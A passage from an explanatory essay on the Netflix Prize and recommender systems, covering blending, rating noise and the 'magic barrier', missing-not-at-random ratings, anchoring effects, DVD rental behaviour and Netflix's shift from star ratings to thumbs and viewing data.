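| Film and customer offsets, time, rating scales | 67% | 67% |
| Number of ratings that day | 10% | 2% |
| Personal taste, including the choice of films | 17% | 25% |
| Blending | 7% | 7% |

These shares are approximate because they combine a probe score for the overall average with quiz scores for everything else, and the 2% also includes an increase from 200 to 2,000 factors. But on either count, personal taste accounts for at most a quarter of the improvement. That quarter matters more to a recommender than its size suggests, because the offsets alone would put the same films at the top of everyone's list.

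### Which films people chose to rate

In *Three levels of addressing the Netflix Prize*, a blog post from late in the contest, Koren wrote that looking at which films people rate, as well as how many stars they give, had "a tremendous effect on prediction accuracy". The scores above don't isolate that effect, but Rendle, Zhang and Koren later measured it on MovieLens 10M, a public collection of ten million film ratings. Their factorization model scored 0.7633 from the stars alone. The score improved to 0.7587 with the dates added, 0.7563 with the choice of films added, and 0.7523 with both.

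The contest made this evidence more useful than it would be in a working recommender. Netflix told contestants which films each customer had rated in the quiz and test sets, and when, and withheld only the star ratings. Koren's models treated those films as part of the customer's record. A company deciding what to recommend doesn't know which films the customer will rate later, or how many they will rate in the same sitting. Koren also says that if the daily count reflects a biased selection of films, a recommender should treat it as noise and remove it.

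### Blending

The gap between Koren's best single model (0.8762) and the winning entry (0.8554) came from combining predictions. Bell and colleagues explain that this helped because the methods had different weaknesses. Most neighbourhood methods worked best with 50 or fewer similar films, so they left out much of what a customer had rated. Factor models used all the ratings but were bad at detecting strong links among a few films, such as the three parts of *The Lord of the Rings*.

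Averaging helps even when two models make very similar mistakes. If both have an RMSE of e and their errors have a correlation of ρ, and neither is too high or too low on average, the average of their predictions has an RMSE of

e × √((1 + ρ) / 2)

If two models each have an RMSE of 0.88 and their errors have a correlation of 0.95, averaging their predictions lowers the RMSE to 0.869. That reduction of 0.011 is larger than the one the best teams achieved between the 2007 and 2008 Progress Prizes.

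The returns from adding more sets of predictions diminished quickly, though. BellKor's 2007 entry combined 107 sets, and by 2009 the merged team had 454 available for testing blends. One of Koren's blending methods scored 0.8603 with all 454 and 0.8606 with a selection of 75. Bell and colleagues concluded that a few well-chosen methods are enough for an excellent practical system, and that the rest are useful mainly for winning competitions.

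The result also held up on the hidden test set. The winners improved on Cinematch by 10.09% on the quiz set and 10.06% on the test set, a gap that *Netflix finishes (and starts)*, a note from the prize ceremony, describes as small. The order of the top two teams means much less. The winners' test score was 0.856704 and The Ensemble's was 0.856714. *Re-Evaluating the Netflix Prize* (Jasberg, 2017) argues that people's inconsistency when they rate the same thing twice could have produced some of the top rankings by chance.

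Careful tuning mattered about as much as new ideas. Rendle, Zhang and Koren report that plain matrix factorization's error on the quiz set fell from 0.9094 in 2007 to 0.8985 with no change to the basic model. They also reviewed five years of research on MovieLens 10M, in which a series of new methods had appeared to beat plain factorization by a wide margin. Earlier papers had reported errors between 0.783 and 0.826 for the plain method. When they set it up properly, its error was 0.7720, and a version with a different fitting procedure reached 0.7633, just ahead of the best new method at 0.7634. They suggest that the contest produced more reliable comparisons because it paid for low error however a team achieved it, whereas researchers get little credit for publishing better results from an old method.

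### Ratings against descriptions

The rules let contestants use outside information about the films, such as casts and keywords. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, none of the top teams ended up using any, because it didn't improve their scores, except possibly for more exact release dates.

Pilászy and Tikk (2009), in *Recommending new movies*, tested how useful a new film's description is for predicting its ratings. They looked for a formula that could use the description alone to approximate the list of factors that matrix factorization learns from ratings. Their method could handle 140,000 descriptive features. They compared its predictions with those of a simple method based on ratings, and found that as few as ten ratings of a new film were more useful than its entire description.

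People may still care what films are about despite this result. If the customers who rate a film highly are those who like other horror films, its ratings already contain most of the information that the label "horror" would add. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* suggests the same explanation, that with so many ratings, the data could substitute for the descriptions. The result also provides little evidence about questionnaires, because contestants had descriptions of films but no customers' descriptions of their own tastes. Nobody could test whether an answer such as "I can't bear anything over two hours" would have improved a prediction.

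### The Napoleon Dynamite problem

Some films remained hard to predict even as the models improved. The best-known example is *Napoleon Dynamite*, a 2004 independent comedy with a cult following. Len Bertoni, a leading contestant, told the New York Times that his predictions for hits such as *Lethal Weapon* were usually within 0.8 stars, but were off by an average of 1.2 stars for *Napoleon Dynamite*. His 25 hardest films also included *Lost in Translation*, *Fahrenheit 9/11*, *Sideways* and *Kill Bill*.

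After the contest, Netflix released the hidden ratings and the winning predictions. Using these, Slee (2009), in *Netflix Prize*, found that the winners had not solved the problem of predicting ratings for *Napoleon Dynamite*. Their RMSE for the film was 1.1934, the highest for any film with more than 50,000 ratings. A few obscure films were harder to predict, but *Napoleon Dynamite* had 116,362 ratings, so its errors added more to contestants' overall RMSE.

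The models may have learned something about who would like the film despite an error of 1.19 stars, because people disagreed sharply about it, which made their ratings harder to predict. If equal numbers of viewers had given it one, two, three, four and five stars, predicting the average for everyone would have produced an RMSE of 1.41, and 1.19 would have been a real improvement. Slee doesn't report the RMSE from predicting the film's actual average, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement the winners predicted. We also can't tell whether customers who had seen the trailer would have done better, because Netflix didn't ask them.

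### Predicting one report from many others

Netflix scored predictions against the stars customers gave. Suppose a man gave five stars to a documentary that bored him, because he would like to be someone who enjoys documentaries. A model that detected his boredom and predicted two stars would have scored worse than one that predicted five.

The contest showed that a large number of self-reports can predict another self-report. Without seeing a customer's rating of a film, the system predicted it far better than the film's average rating did. This is good evidence that a recommender can partly infer preferences that users haven't reported simply because nobody has asked.

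The contest is much weaker evidence that behaviour is a better guide than what people say. Knowing which films customers chose to rate improved predictions of the ratings they gave. But predictions were scored only against those ratings, even when a customer's choices suggested a different preference. Testing whether behaviour is the better guide would require some other outcome, such as whether the customer finished the film or rented another by the same director, and a reason to think that this outcome was closer to what the customer really wanted.

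The contest also did not compare the system's predictions with customers' own forecasts of their ratings, which Netflix did not ask for. Some of the ratings may themselves have been forecasts, since *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* points out that customers could rate a rented film without watching it. The data don't show which ones were.

### What a low RMSE leaves open

RMSE has limits even as a measure of how well a system predicts star ratings. Most recommenders show a short list of suggestions, so their usefulness depends on which films come first. Here is an invented example with two models and one customer.

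| | Customer's rating | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First film | 5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Second film | 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Third film | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| RMSE | | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Model A has less than half the error of Model B, but it recommends the wrong film first. Cremonesi, Koren and Turrin (2010), in *Performance of Recommender Algorithms on Top-n Recommendation Tasks*, tested a range of methods on short lists and found that a lower RMSE often did not lead to better lists. Koren had been on the winning team a year earlier. *Recommender Systems* (2023), an introductory survey, says that researchers now mostly treat recommendation as a ranking task, and that many effective methods produce scores that can't be read as ratings.

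The contest's ranking of the methods may not hold elsewhere either. Koren and colleagues concluded from the contest that factorization was superior to classic neighbourhood methods. But *Beyond Collaborative Filtering* (Sun, 2024) cites a later comparison of 20 methods across many datasets in which a simple neighbourhood method had the best average rank, 2.3. Any of the methods could come first, depending on the dataset and measure.

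A single average can also hide large errors for particular people, a problem that *Beyond RMSE and MAE* (2024) raises about all measures of this kind. A system with an RMSE of 0.8 for nine tenths of its customers and 1.2 for the rest would have an overall RMSE of 0.85, slightly better than the winning score. Customers with unusual tastes, who might need a recommender most, could get predictions about as bad as those for *Napoleon Dynamite*.

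Readers who replied to Koren's blog post had other complaints. One pointed out that a film predicted to get 3.5 stars, give or take 0.2, may be a safer choice than one predicted to get 4 stars, give or take 1. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the customer would give the film under three stars is less than 1% in the first case and about 16% in the second. The contest required only a single number for each prediction. Daniel Tunkelang, a Netflix customer, said he got little out of predicted ratings. A friend who recommends a film explains why, so Tunkelang can correct a mistaken assumption, for example by saying that he likes British comedy but not slapstick. RMSE doesn't measure whether customers understand a recommendation or are glad they followed it.

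The contest also had no way to measure accuracy on films that people never chose to rate. *Sample completion, structured correlation, and Netflix problems* (2025) quotes Netflix as saying that the data "reflect the distribution of all ratings received by Netflix", which differs from the distribution of opinions customers would have had if they had watched everything. Suppose Joe watches only the horror films he expects to enjoy and gives nearly all of them four stars. A model that predicts four stars for every horror film will do well on his held-out ratings, but it may be badly wrong about the horror films he avoids. Statisticians call the absent ratings missing not at random, because whether a rating exists depends partly on what it would have been. To find out how well the winning system predicted the missing ratings, Netflix would have had to pick films at random and persuade customers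 to watch them.

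## How reliable ratings are as reports of taste

The Netflix Prize scored predictions against the ratings customers had entered. If a customer gave *Sideways* three stars but would have given it four a week later, a prediction of four still counted as an error of one star.

### Rating the same film twice

Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver measured how consistently people rate films in 2009 by having them rate the same films more than once. The RMSE between one set of ratings and another ranged from 0.557 to 0.8156 stars. *Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) reports that 40% of the participants gave ratings inconsistent with their earlier ones.

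Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, had 67 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland watch trailers and rate five of them five times each. Other trailers in between made it harder to remember the earlier ratings. In 213 of the 335 combinations of person and trailer, the rating changed at least once. Even for the trailer with the steadiest ratings, only half the participants gave the same rating every time.

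Some inconsistency in ratings is due to carelessness, but a rating also depends on the wording of the question, the rater's mood, what they compare the film with and how long ago they saw it, as *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) explains. Someone who gives *Fargo* five stars on leaving the cinema and four stars a year later may have reported their taste accurately both times.

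In other cases people may have no settled opinion to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) looks at repeat scores in PRISM, a collection of feedback on language models' answers. One person scored the same neutral answer to "Is Kanye a good role model?" 87 once and 54 another time. The researchers attributed 32% of the inconsistencies to cases like this, where somebody could reasonably judge the answer by more than one standard. In another 57%, they saw nothing in the content that could plausibly give anyone a stable preference. The sample was small, at most 136 repeats.

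### The magic barrier

If people's ratings vary like this, no algorithm can predict them perfectly. Herlocker and colleagues speculated about such a limit in 2004 and called it the "magic barrier". Al Jurdi and colleagues recount that Herlocker's group had noticed that many new algorithms had an average error of about 0.73 stars on film ratings, and that well-tuned algorithms performed about equally well. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* (Said and colleagues, 2012) defines the barrier as the lowest error we can expect from any algorithm.

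Suppose Joe's opinion of *Heat* lies halfway between three and four stars, and he picks one or the other at random. A perfect system would predict 3.5 and still be off by half a star every time, so the barrier for this rating is an RMSE of 0.5. If Joe rates the film twice, his ratings will match half the time and differ by one star the other half, so the RMSE between them is √0.5, or about 0.71. This is higher than the barrier because both ratings contain noise, while a perfect prediction has none.

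More generally, if both ratings carry independent noise with a standard deviation of σ, then

average squared gap = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

and the noise in one rating is the RMSE between the two divided by √2. For the gaps that Amatriain and colleagues found, this gives 0.39 to 0.58 stars. We can compare the squares of these figures with the winning entry's squared error in the Netflix Prize, 0.8567² or 0.734.

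| Source of the estimate | Noise in one rating, in stars | Share of the winners' squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap, 0.557 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Largest gap, 0.8156 | 0.58 | 45% |
| Jasberg and Sizov's estimate for Netflix | 0.67 | 61% |

So between a fifth and just under a half of the winners' remaining error could have been noise that no system could predict, or more if Jasberg and Sizov are right. These figures are only illustrations, because the people in the experiments were not the Netflix customers and rated under different conditions. Jasberg and Sizov assumed that ratings on Netflix varied as much as their participants' ratings of trailers. They may also have overstated how much those trailer ratings varied. They put the barrier for the trailers at 0.733 stars, but this covers only the 213 combinations in which the rating changed. Counting the other 122 as perfectly consistent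 would lower it to about 0.58.

Dividing by √2 greatly changes how we judge the contest. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, skips this step and uses the whole gap between two ratings to estimate the barrier. By that definition, the largest gap in the 2009 study would account for 91% of the winners' squared error, and the contest would have come close to the limit of possible accuracy.

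The √2 rule can understate the noise if people remember their first rating and repeat it, or overstate it if their tastes change between sessions, since part of the gap is then a real change that a system might be able to predict.

Some people are also much less consistent than others. Bellogín and colleagues used 6,299 repeat ratings by 306 users of Moviepilot, a film recommendation site, to look for a way to identify inconsistent users without asking them to rate anything twice. The best indicator they found was how much a person's ratings varied among similar films. When they split MovieLens users in half by this measure, a standard method had an RMSE of 0.974 for the half whose ratings varied less and 1.195 for the other half. Part of that difference is to be expected, because someone who gives every comedy three stars is easy to predict even if those ratings don't reflect their taste.

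Repeat ratings also can't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time. A man who gives five stars to documentaries that bore him, because he wishes he enjoyed them, may well do the same next year. Habits in using the scale are just as repeatable. *Interface Design to Mitigate Inflation in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that a song's rating depended more on who gave it than on the song. Matrix factorization can use an offset to correct for a customer who rates everything generously, but if he is generous only to documentaries, the model will represent that as a preference for them.

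Al Jurdi and colleagues think much of the research on the magic barrier has missed Herlocker's point. They read the original paper as suggesting other measurements, such as how well a system explains its recommendations or how little data it needs, rather than calling for a more exact figure for the limit.

### Songs people chose and songs picked at random

The Netflix data had no ratings for films that customers had avoided. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007) collected such ratings for songs from users of LaunchCast, a Yahoo radio service that let listeners rate songs from one to five. In August and September 2006, 35,786 listeners took part. The main results cover 5,400 listeners who had already rated at least ten of the songs in the study.

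The researchers first asked listeners about their habits, and about 65% said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. If they heard a song they loved, 94% said they would rate it "very often", compared with 78% for a song they hated and 37% for one they felt neutral about. In a follow-up paper, *Recommender Systems: Missing Data and Statistical Model Estimation*, the same team points out that rating songs was the only way to control what LaunchCast played. Listeners therefore had good reason to rate songs they wanted to hear more or less often, but little reason to rate the rest. On a site that uses ratings differently, the bias could take another form.

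Each listener then rated ten songs picked at random from a list of 1,000, with a thirty-second clip of each. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these songs than among the songs listeners had chosen to rate. About 1,700 of the ratings were for songs that the same person had rated before, and the two ratings agreed well. This suggests that the method works for songs people already know, but thirty seconds may not be long enough to judge an unfamiliar one.

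From the two sets of ratings, Marlin and colleagues estimated that a listener had a 1.4% chance of having rated a song they would give one star, and a 22.5% chance for a song they would give five. These estimates are compatible with the survey, in which most people said they very often rated songs they hated, because the survey asked about songs they had heard. LaunchCast chose songs to suit listeners' earlier ratings, so they would rarely have heard the ones they hated.

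We can see how this misleads a recommender system by imagining a listener whose opinions of 5,000 songs are spread evenly over the five ratings. The chances in the table are Marlin and colleagues' estimates.

| Stars he would give | Songs | Chance that he has rated one | Ratings recorded | Weight (1 ÷ chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.4% | 14 | 71.4 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.1% | 11 | 90.9 |
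| 3 | 1,000 | 2.7% | 27 | 37.0 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 6.3% | 63 | 15.9 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 22.5% | 225 | 4.4 |

His average opinion is 3 stars, but his recorded ratings average 4.4. Testing a model on some of the recorded ratings wouldn't reveal this gap. On those ratings, a model that predicts five stars for every song has an average error of 0.61 stars, while one that always predicts three is off by 1.62. Over all 5,000 songs, their average errors are 2.0 and 1.2, so the test favours the worse model.

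The follow-up paper considers the extreme case of a site that records only five-star ratings. A model trained on that site's data would learn to predict five stars for everything and would make no errors in any test on the same site's data, even if users would have given one star to every item they hadn't rated. YouTube was close to this around 2009, when about 90% of its ratings were five stars.

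### Correcting for the missing ratings

Marlin and colleagues dealt with the problem by modelling the missing ratings as well as the recorded ones. Their program sorted listeners into groups with similar tastes and estimated how likely each group was to give each song one star, two stars and so on. It also used the chances in the table to account for why most cells were empty. The imaginary listener has 14 recorded one-star ratings, and each had a 1.4% chance of being recorded, so he would probably give one star to about 1,000 songs. The same calculation for the other rows gives an average of 2.9 stars for the songs he hasn't rated.

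The correction reduced the average error on randomly chosen songs from 1.21 stars to 0.71. Without it, making the model more complex improved its fit to the recorded ratings but slightly worsened its predictions for the random songs. In the follow-up, matrix factorization and a neighbourhood method predicted ratings for random songs, and ranked those songs, much less accurately than the corrected models did. The selected ratings therefore affected predictions for some songs more than others, since raising every prediction by the same amount would have left the order unchanged.

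But the large improvement depended on knowing the chances, which Marlin and colleagues had worked out from the random ratings of 400 other participants. When the program had to estimate the chances itself, even starting from those figures, the improvement was much smaller. It tended to explain the data by treating nearly all the missing ratings as twos.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, use a simpler correction from medical statistics. They compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug. If doctors give a drug mostly to patients who they expect will benefit, the results for those patients don't show how well it would work for everyone else. One remedy is to give more weight to the kinds of patient who seldom receive it. For ratings, this means dividing each error by its propensity, the chance that the rating would be recorded:

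estimated average error = (1 / number of cells) × sum over recorded ratings of (error / propensity)

In the table, each one-star rating counts about 71 times and each five-star rating 4.4 times. The estimated errors for the two models are then 2.0 and 1.2, the correct values. Training uses the same weighting, dividing each squared error in the matrix factorization formula by the rating's propensity.

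Schnabel and colleagues first tried weighting in a simulation based on MovieLens, where they knew every rating. One set of predictions had five stars for some ratings that were really one star, so its true average error was 0.102 stars. The usual calculation gave an error of only 0.011 because so few of the one-star ratings were visible, while the weighted calculation gave 0.102, the same as the true error.

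They then tested weighting on real ratings. On the Yahoo songs, it nearly halved factorization's squared error on random items, from 1.891 to 0.989. They also set up a mock online shop with 300 coats and asked 290 people to find the one they most wanted to buy. Each person then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. Weighting reduced the squared error on the random coats by only 9%, from 1.202 to 1.093.

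One difference between the two tests is how the researchers estimated propensities. For the songs, they used a small sample of the random ratings, as Marlin and colleagues had. For the coats, they used information such as the shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted the coat, assuming that this explained which coats people looked at. If shoppers avoided a coat for a reason that wasn't in the data, the weights would be wrong.

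Weighting also magnifies noise. If the imaginary listener clicks one star by accident, the mistake counts as 71 songs. If a viewer would never watch a certain kind of film, there are no ratings to weight. A company that runs its own recommender can avoid much of this by asking some users to rate items picked at random, as Yahoo did, but it then has to persuade them to listen to songs they may dislike.

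### Ratings that follow the prediction

LaunchCast influenced people's ratings by choosing which songs they heard. *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (2025) raises the same concern about MovieLens, whose ratings may mostly be for films that its own algorithms recommended. A recommender can also influence more directly how many stars a user gives, by showing its prediction first.

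For *Is seeing believing?* (2003), Cosley, Lam and colleagues asked people to re-rate films. According to slides by Gediminas Adomavicius, people were largely consistent when they saw no predicted rating, but when the system showed them one, their new ratings moved towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring. Since the participants were rating films from memory, they may have used the prediction to fill in what they had forgotten.

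In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues asked people to rate a television programme straight after watching it, to reduce the role of memory. Across three laboratory experiments, two of which used television programmes, people's ratings still shifted towards the predictions they were shown. For *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (2019), the same team showed people predicted ratings for jokes, some of which had been raised or lowered by a star, and looked for ways to display ratings that would reduce the effect.

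It is harder to tell whether a prediction changes what people enjoy or only the number they click. Adomavicius and colleagues report that recommendations affect people's economic behaviour as well as their ratings, so the effect probably isn't confined to the number. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes a field experiment in which recommendations changed how much MovieLens members expected to like films they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched. If a high prediction makes someone enjoy a film more, their high rating accurately reflects a taste that the system helped to create.

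Anchoring makes a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose people would give a film three stars on average, but the system shows them a prediction of four, which pulls their ratings 30% of the way towards it (an invented figure). They then give the film 3.3 stars on average, so the system's error appears to be 0.7 stars instead of 1, even though it predicts their taste no better.

If the system then trains on those ratings, its mistake lasts longer but can still fade. In the example, a system that relied only on the latest ratings would next display 3.3 stars, and people would give the film 3.09, then 3.03 in the following round. A system that averaged old and new ratings would take longer to correct itself.

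A prediction that is too low is more likely to persist than one that is too high. If the system wrongly predicts two stars for a film, it will rarely recommend it, so few people will watch it and add ratings that could correct the mistake. The ratings it does get will come disproportionately from people who went looking for it, and if the site displays the low prediction, even they may rate the film lower than they otherwise would have.

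Netflix showed its customers ratings predicted by Cinematch, its existing recommendation system, and these predictions probably influenced some of the ratings in the contest data. If so, contestants were predicting a mixture of customers' tastes and Cinematch's estimates of those tastes. Netflix didn't publish the predictions that customers had seen, so contestants had no direct way to separate the two.

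### How much of a rating the system can predict

Ratings still contain a good deal of usable information. Predicting the overall average for every Netflix rating gave a squared error of 1.276, roughly the variance of the ratings. We can roughly break down that variance using the winners' result and the range of noise from the 2009 study.

| Part of the variation in ratings | Squared error | Share |
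|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the winning entry | 0.54 | 42% |
| Noise between one rating and the next | 0.16 to 0.33 | 12% to 26% |
| Consistent, but not predicted | 0.40 to 0.58 | 31% to 45% |

The noise figures again come from different people, so the last two rows are only approximate.

Noise of this size does little harm to a system with millions of ratings because it mostly averages out. If one rating has noise of 0.58 stars, the average of 10,000 independent ratings has noise of less than 0.01 stars. The system estimates each customer's factors from far fewer ratings, but the penalty in matrix factorization limits how much a few odd ratings can change them.

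More ratings don't remove the effects of selection or anchoring. If only fans rate a horror film, a million ratings will give a precise estimate of what fans think of it. The breakdown therefore applies only to films that customers chose to rate, and some of the 42% may reflect Cinematch's influence on those customers.

The last row of the table covers opinions that customers would report the same way twice, but that the winners could not infer from everyone's ratings. Customers may know some of these before they watch anything. For example, someone who can't stand a film's lead actor could have told Netflix.

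## What people plan to watch and what they watch

People who rented DVDs by post chose each film twice. They added it to a queue days or weeks ahead, and later decided which of the discs at home to watch that evening. Comparing the two choices lets researchers study people like the subscriber who says she loves foreign documentaries but watches a police series, without relying on what they say about themselves.

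In an earlier laboratory study, *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) asked volunteers to choose from 24 videos. The Wall Street Journal later described the list as a mix of "low-brow" films such as *Groundhog Day* and "high-brow" ones such as *Schindler's List*. Volunteers picked low-brow films more often when choosing for the same day than when choosing for later.

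Read and colleagues called the two kinds of film vices and virtues. A vice brings a small reward now and a large harm later, and a virtue does the opposite. The terms suit cigarettes and exercise better than films. A writer quoted in Crooked Timber's *More on Netflix* (2004) objected that the two kinds of film hardly differ in how much they harm the viewer, apart perhaps from some wasted time.

### The Quickflix records

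In *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009) looked for the same shift among customers of Quickflix, an Australian online DVD rental company. Customers on its most popular plan paid a flat monthly fee to keep three discs at a time, with no late fees. Whenever a customer returned a disc, Quickflix mailed the highest-ranked film in their queue that was in stock. The data cover 4,474 customers, who rented 101,545 DVDs between March and June 2006.

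The researchers distinguished "should" films, which mainly offer long-term benefits, from "want" films, which mainly offer short-term pleasure. They paid 145 Americans to score films from 1 to 7 on each quality, then subtracted the "want" score from the "should" score. This gave them scores for 500 films in the Quickflix catalogue. They worked out how genre, age, classification and other features affected these scores, and used the results to score the rest of the 17,258 films. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 documentary about the war in Papua New Guinea, came out as the strongest "should" film. The strongest "want" film was *The Story of Ricky*, a violent science-fiction horror film.

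These scores came from strangers, so they don't show whether a particular customer ordered *Kokoda Frontline* out of a sense of duty or because he loves old newsreels. The features also explained only 44% of the variation in the 500 scores, and errors of this kind tend to make any real effect look smaller.

Customers kept "should" films slightly longer. The same customer kept a film about 2% longer for each standard deviation it leaned towards "should", which is roughly six hours on an average rental of 12 days. Milkman and colleagues estimate that a customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a strongly "should" film, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*, which is near the other end of the scale.

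They also looked for customers who changed their minds about which film to watch first. They took 11,964 pairs of films that a customer had rented one after the other, with the preferred film first, and checked which film the customer returned first.

| First film in the pair | Pairs | Returned in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| More of a "should" film than the second | 6,019 | 13.3% |
| More of a "want" film than the second | 5,945 | 11.3% |

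The gap was 1.3 percentage points after adjusting for differences between customers and in the films' lengths. The paper's summary describes this as "a 1.3% increase", but it is a rise of about 11% relative to the overall rate of about 12%.

Most reversals had little to do with the distinction, since they were nearly as common when the "want" film came first. If the rate had been 11.3% in both rows, there would have been only about 120 fewer reversals out of 1,478. The real effect may be larger, because in some pairs the second film must have arrived after the customer had watched the first, so the customer couldn't have reversed the order.

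### Why people put films off

Milkman and colleagues attribute the delays to present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever is enjoyable now. On this account, the customer does want to see *Kokoda Frontline*, but each night she would rather watch it later.

She might instead be saving it for a suitable evening. With three discs at home, it can make sense to leave one demanding film on the shelf and keep exchanging the other two. The researchers allowed for running time, but not for how much concentration a film needs. Some of their results by genre fit this explanation. Customers kept foreign films about 5% longer than otherwise similar films, perhaps because subtitles are hard work after a long day. They kept documentaries only about 1% longer, which could be chance, even though being a documentary raised a film's "should" score more than any other feature did.

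Milkman and colleagues' main reply is that the delays shrank with experience, which they argue would not have happened if waiting had been sensible. Customers with an average number of past rentals kept a film 2.1% longer for each standard deviation it moved towards "should", while customers one standard deviation more experienced kept it 1.3% longer. Customers didn't order fewer "should" films as they gained experience, so they seem to have become better at carrying out their plans.

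This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because people who rent many films may differ from people who rent few even if nobody learns anything. The researchers therefore analysed about 1,900 frequent renters individually, and found that the delays shrank with experience for 51.4% of them. They report this as statistically significant, but by an ordinary binomial test, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. The delays could also shrink because customers who save films for the right evening learn how often such evenings come.

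Milkman and colleagues also surveyed 121 people who remembered renting a "should" film before a "want" film but returning it after. About 64% said the "want" film was more appealing when the moment came, 31% said they were saving the "should" film for when they were in the mood, and 4% said they held on to the "should" film because they liked it so much. Both explanations probably apply to some people, though someone who is wrong about their future moods could also honestly say they were waiting to be in the mood.

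The customers may still have meant to watch the "should" films, since they went on ordering them and kept most of them only slightly longer than the rest. Quickflix recorded when a disc came back, but not whether anyone had watched or enjoyed it, so we can't tell whether customers who reversed their plans were happier than if they had followed them. A recommender that treated every delay as dislike would offer these customers fewer documentaries, even though some of them may just have lacked the time to watch.

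### How Netflix moved from stars to plays

Netflix had the same kind of queue, along with billions of star ratings, and it used some methods from the contest to predict more ratings. According to *Big & Personal* (Amatriain, 2013), the company took matrix factorization and a restricted Boltzmann machine, a type of neural network, from the 107 methods that BellKor combined to win the first Progress Prize. A simple blend of the two had an RMSE of 0.88, about 7.5% better than Cinematch, compared with an 8.43% improvement for all 107. Netflix's engineers still had to adapt both methods to handle more than five billion ratings instead of 100 million, and to keep up as customers added new ones.

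Netflix never used the blend that won the million-dollar prize. In the company blog post *Netflix Recommendations*, Amatriain and Basilico (2012) explained that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort" (quoted in FlowingData, 2012) and that the company had by then moved its focus beyond predicting ratings.

Streaming was a large part of the reason. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) reports that when Netflix posted discs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched a film. Once it streamed films, Netflix could record what people played, when, on what device and for how long, as well as which recommendations they saw and ignored. Streaming also let people choose a film to watch immediately, rather than queue a disc for the following week. The Quickflix results suggest that "want" films have a slight advantage when people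 choose for immediate viewing.

The company did not throw the plans away. In 2013 its members were still adding millions of titles to their queues every day, and Amatriain lists these among the data Netflix could use, along with searches, scrolling and the time people spent on a page. Predicted stars became one ingredient among many. Amatriain gives a simplified formula for ranking titles:

score = w₁ × popularity + w₂ × predicted rating + b

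A program learns the weights, w₁ and w₂, from past examples of what members did and did not choose. If the weights are 1 and 0.2 and b is zero, a film with a popularity of 0.9 and a predicted rating of 3.5 stars scores 1.6. A film with a popularity of 0.4 scores only 1.3, even with a predicted rating of 4.5 stars.

In 2015 Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wrote that Netflix had found "much better ways to help people find videos to watch" than focusing on high predicted ratings. They also thought that what customers said they wanted from the service was a poor guide, since customers asked for as much choice as possible but did better with a few good options. For example, Netflix had two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. People tended to think the list that included the original British series was better, but the other list, which gave more weight to popularity, did better in tests on members.

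In those tests, Netflix gave different groups of members different algorithms for two to six months, then compared how much they watched and how many cancelled. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt argue that because members can easily cancel, keeping them subscribed is roughly the same as giving them value. Retention is a better standard than clicks, but people also keep subscriptions out of inertia, or for one programme that the children like. Hours of viewing are also biased, as Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge, because a series with sixty episodes adds far more hours than a film that somebody loved.

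### Why Netflix replaced stars with thumbs

In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Cameron Johnson, Netflix's director of product innovation, explained in the company's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* that many members misunderstood the stars. Stars on shopping and restaurant sites contribute to a public average, so people thought they were writing reviews when they were supposed to be training their own recommendations. Samuelson (2017), in *Netflix Is Replacing Star Ratings With Thumbs Up or Thumbs Down*, reports that Netflix had tested the thumbs on hundreds of thousands of users the year before, and that they produced 200% more ratings.

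Ryan reported in RetailWire that Netflix had also found that people rated like critics. They scored a film's quality rather than their own enjoyment, and often gave documentaries five stars. They weren't necessarily flattering themselves, because someone can sincerely believe that a documentary is excellent and not want to watch another.

Netflix therefore still asked members for their opinions after replacing stars with thumbs, but the new question was closer to what it needed to know. A thumbs-down also removed the title from the member's homepage. Three times as many answers are not necessarily more accurate, and Netflix didn't compare in its announcement how well stars and thumbs predicted what people enjoyed. The company also replaced the predicted star rating beside each title with a "% Match" score, based only on the member's viewing habits and behaviour.

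Netflix's recommendation system still uses plays and thumbs. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, describe it as optimising for these and other signals, such as viewing time, that stand in for whether members will stay subscribed in the long run. According to Netflix's help page, the system also uses the time of day, preferred languages and device, but not demographic information such as age and gender.

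### How much the recommendations add

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate what Netflix viewers like from what the homepage puts in front of them. They used 35 days of viewing by about two million American members, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. Their model gives each title a value for each viewer on each day:

value = taste + placement + chance

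The taste part multiplies a list for the viewer by a list for the title, as matrix factorization does, but a neural network recalculates the viewer's list from everything they have watched so far. The placement part is a bonus for titles that the homepage displays prominently. The researchers could estimate this bonus because Netflix varies some recommendations at random, so viewers with similar histories see different titles. They checked the model against a separate experiment in which Netflix showed some kinds of title more often and others less often. The model's predictions of what people would switch to correlated at 0.86 with what they actually switched to.

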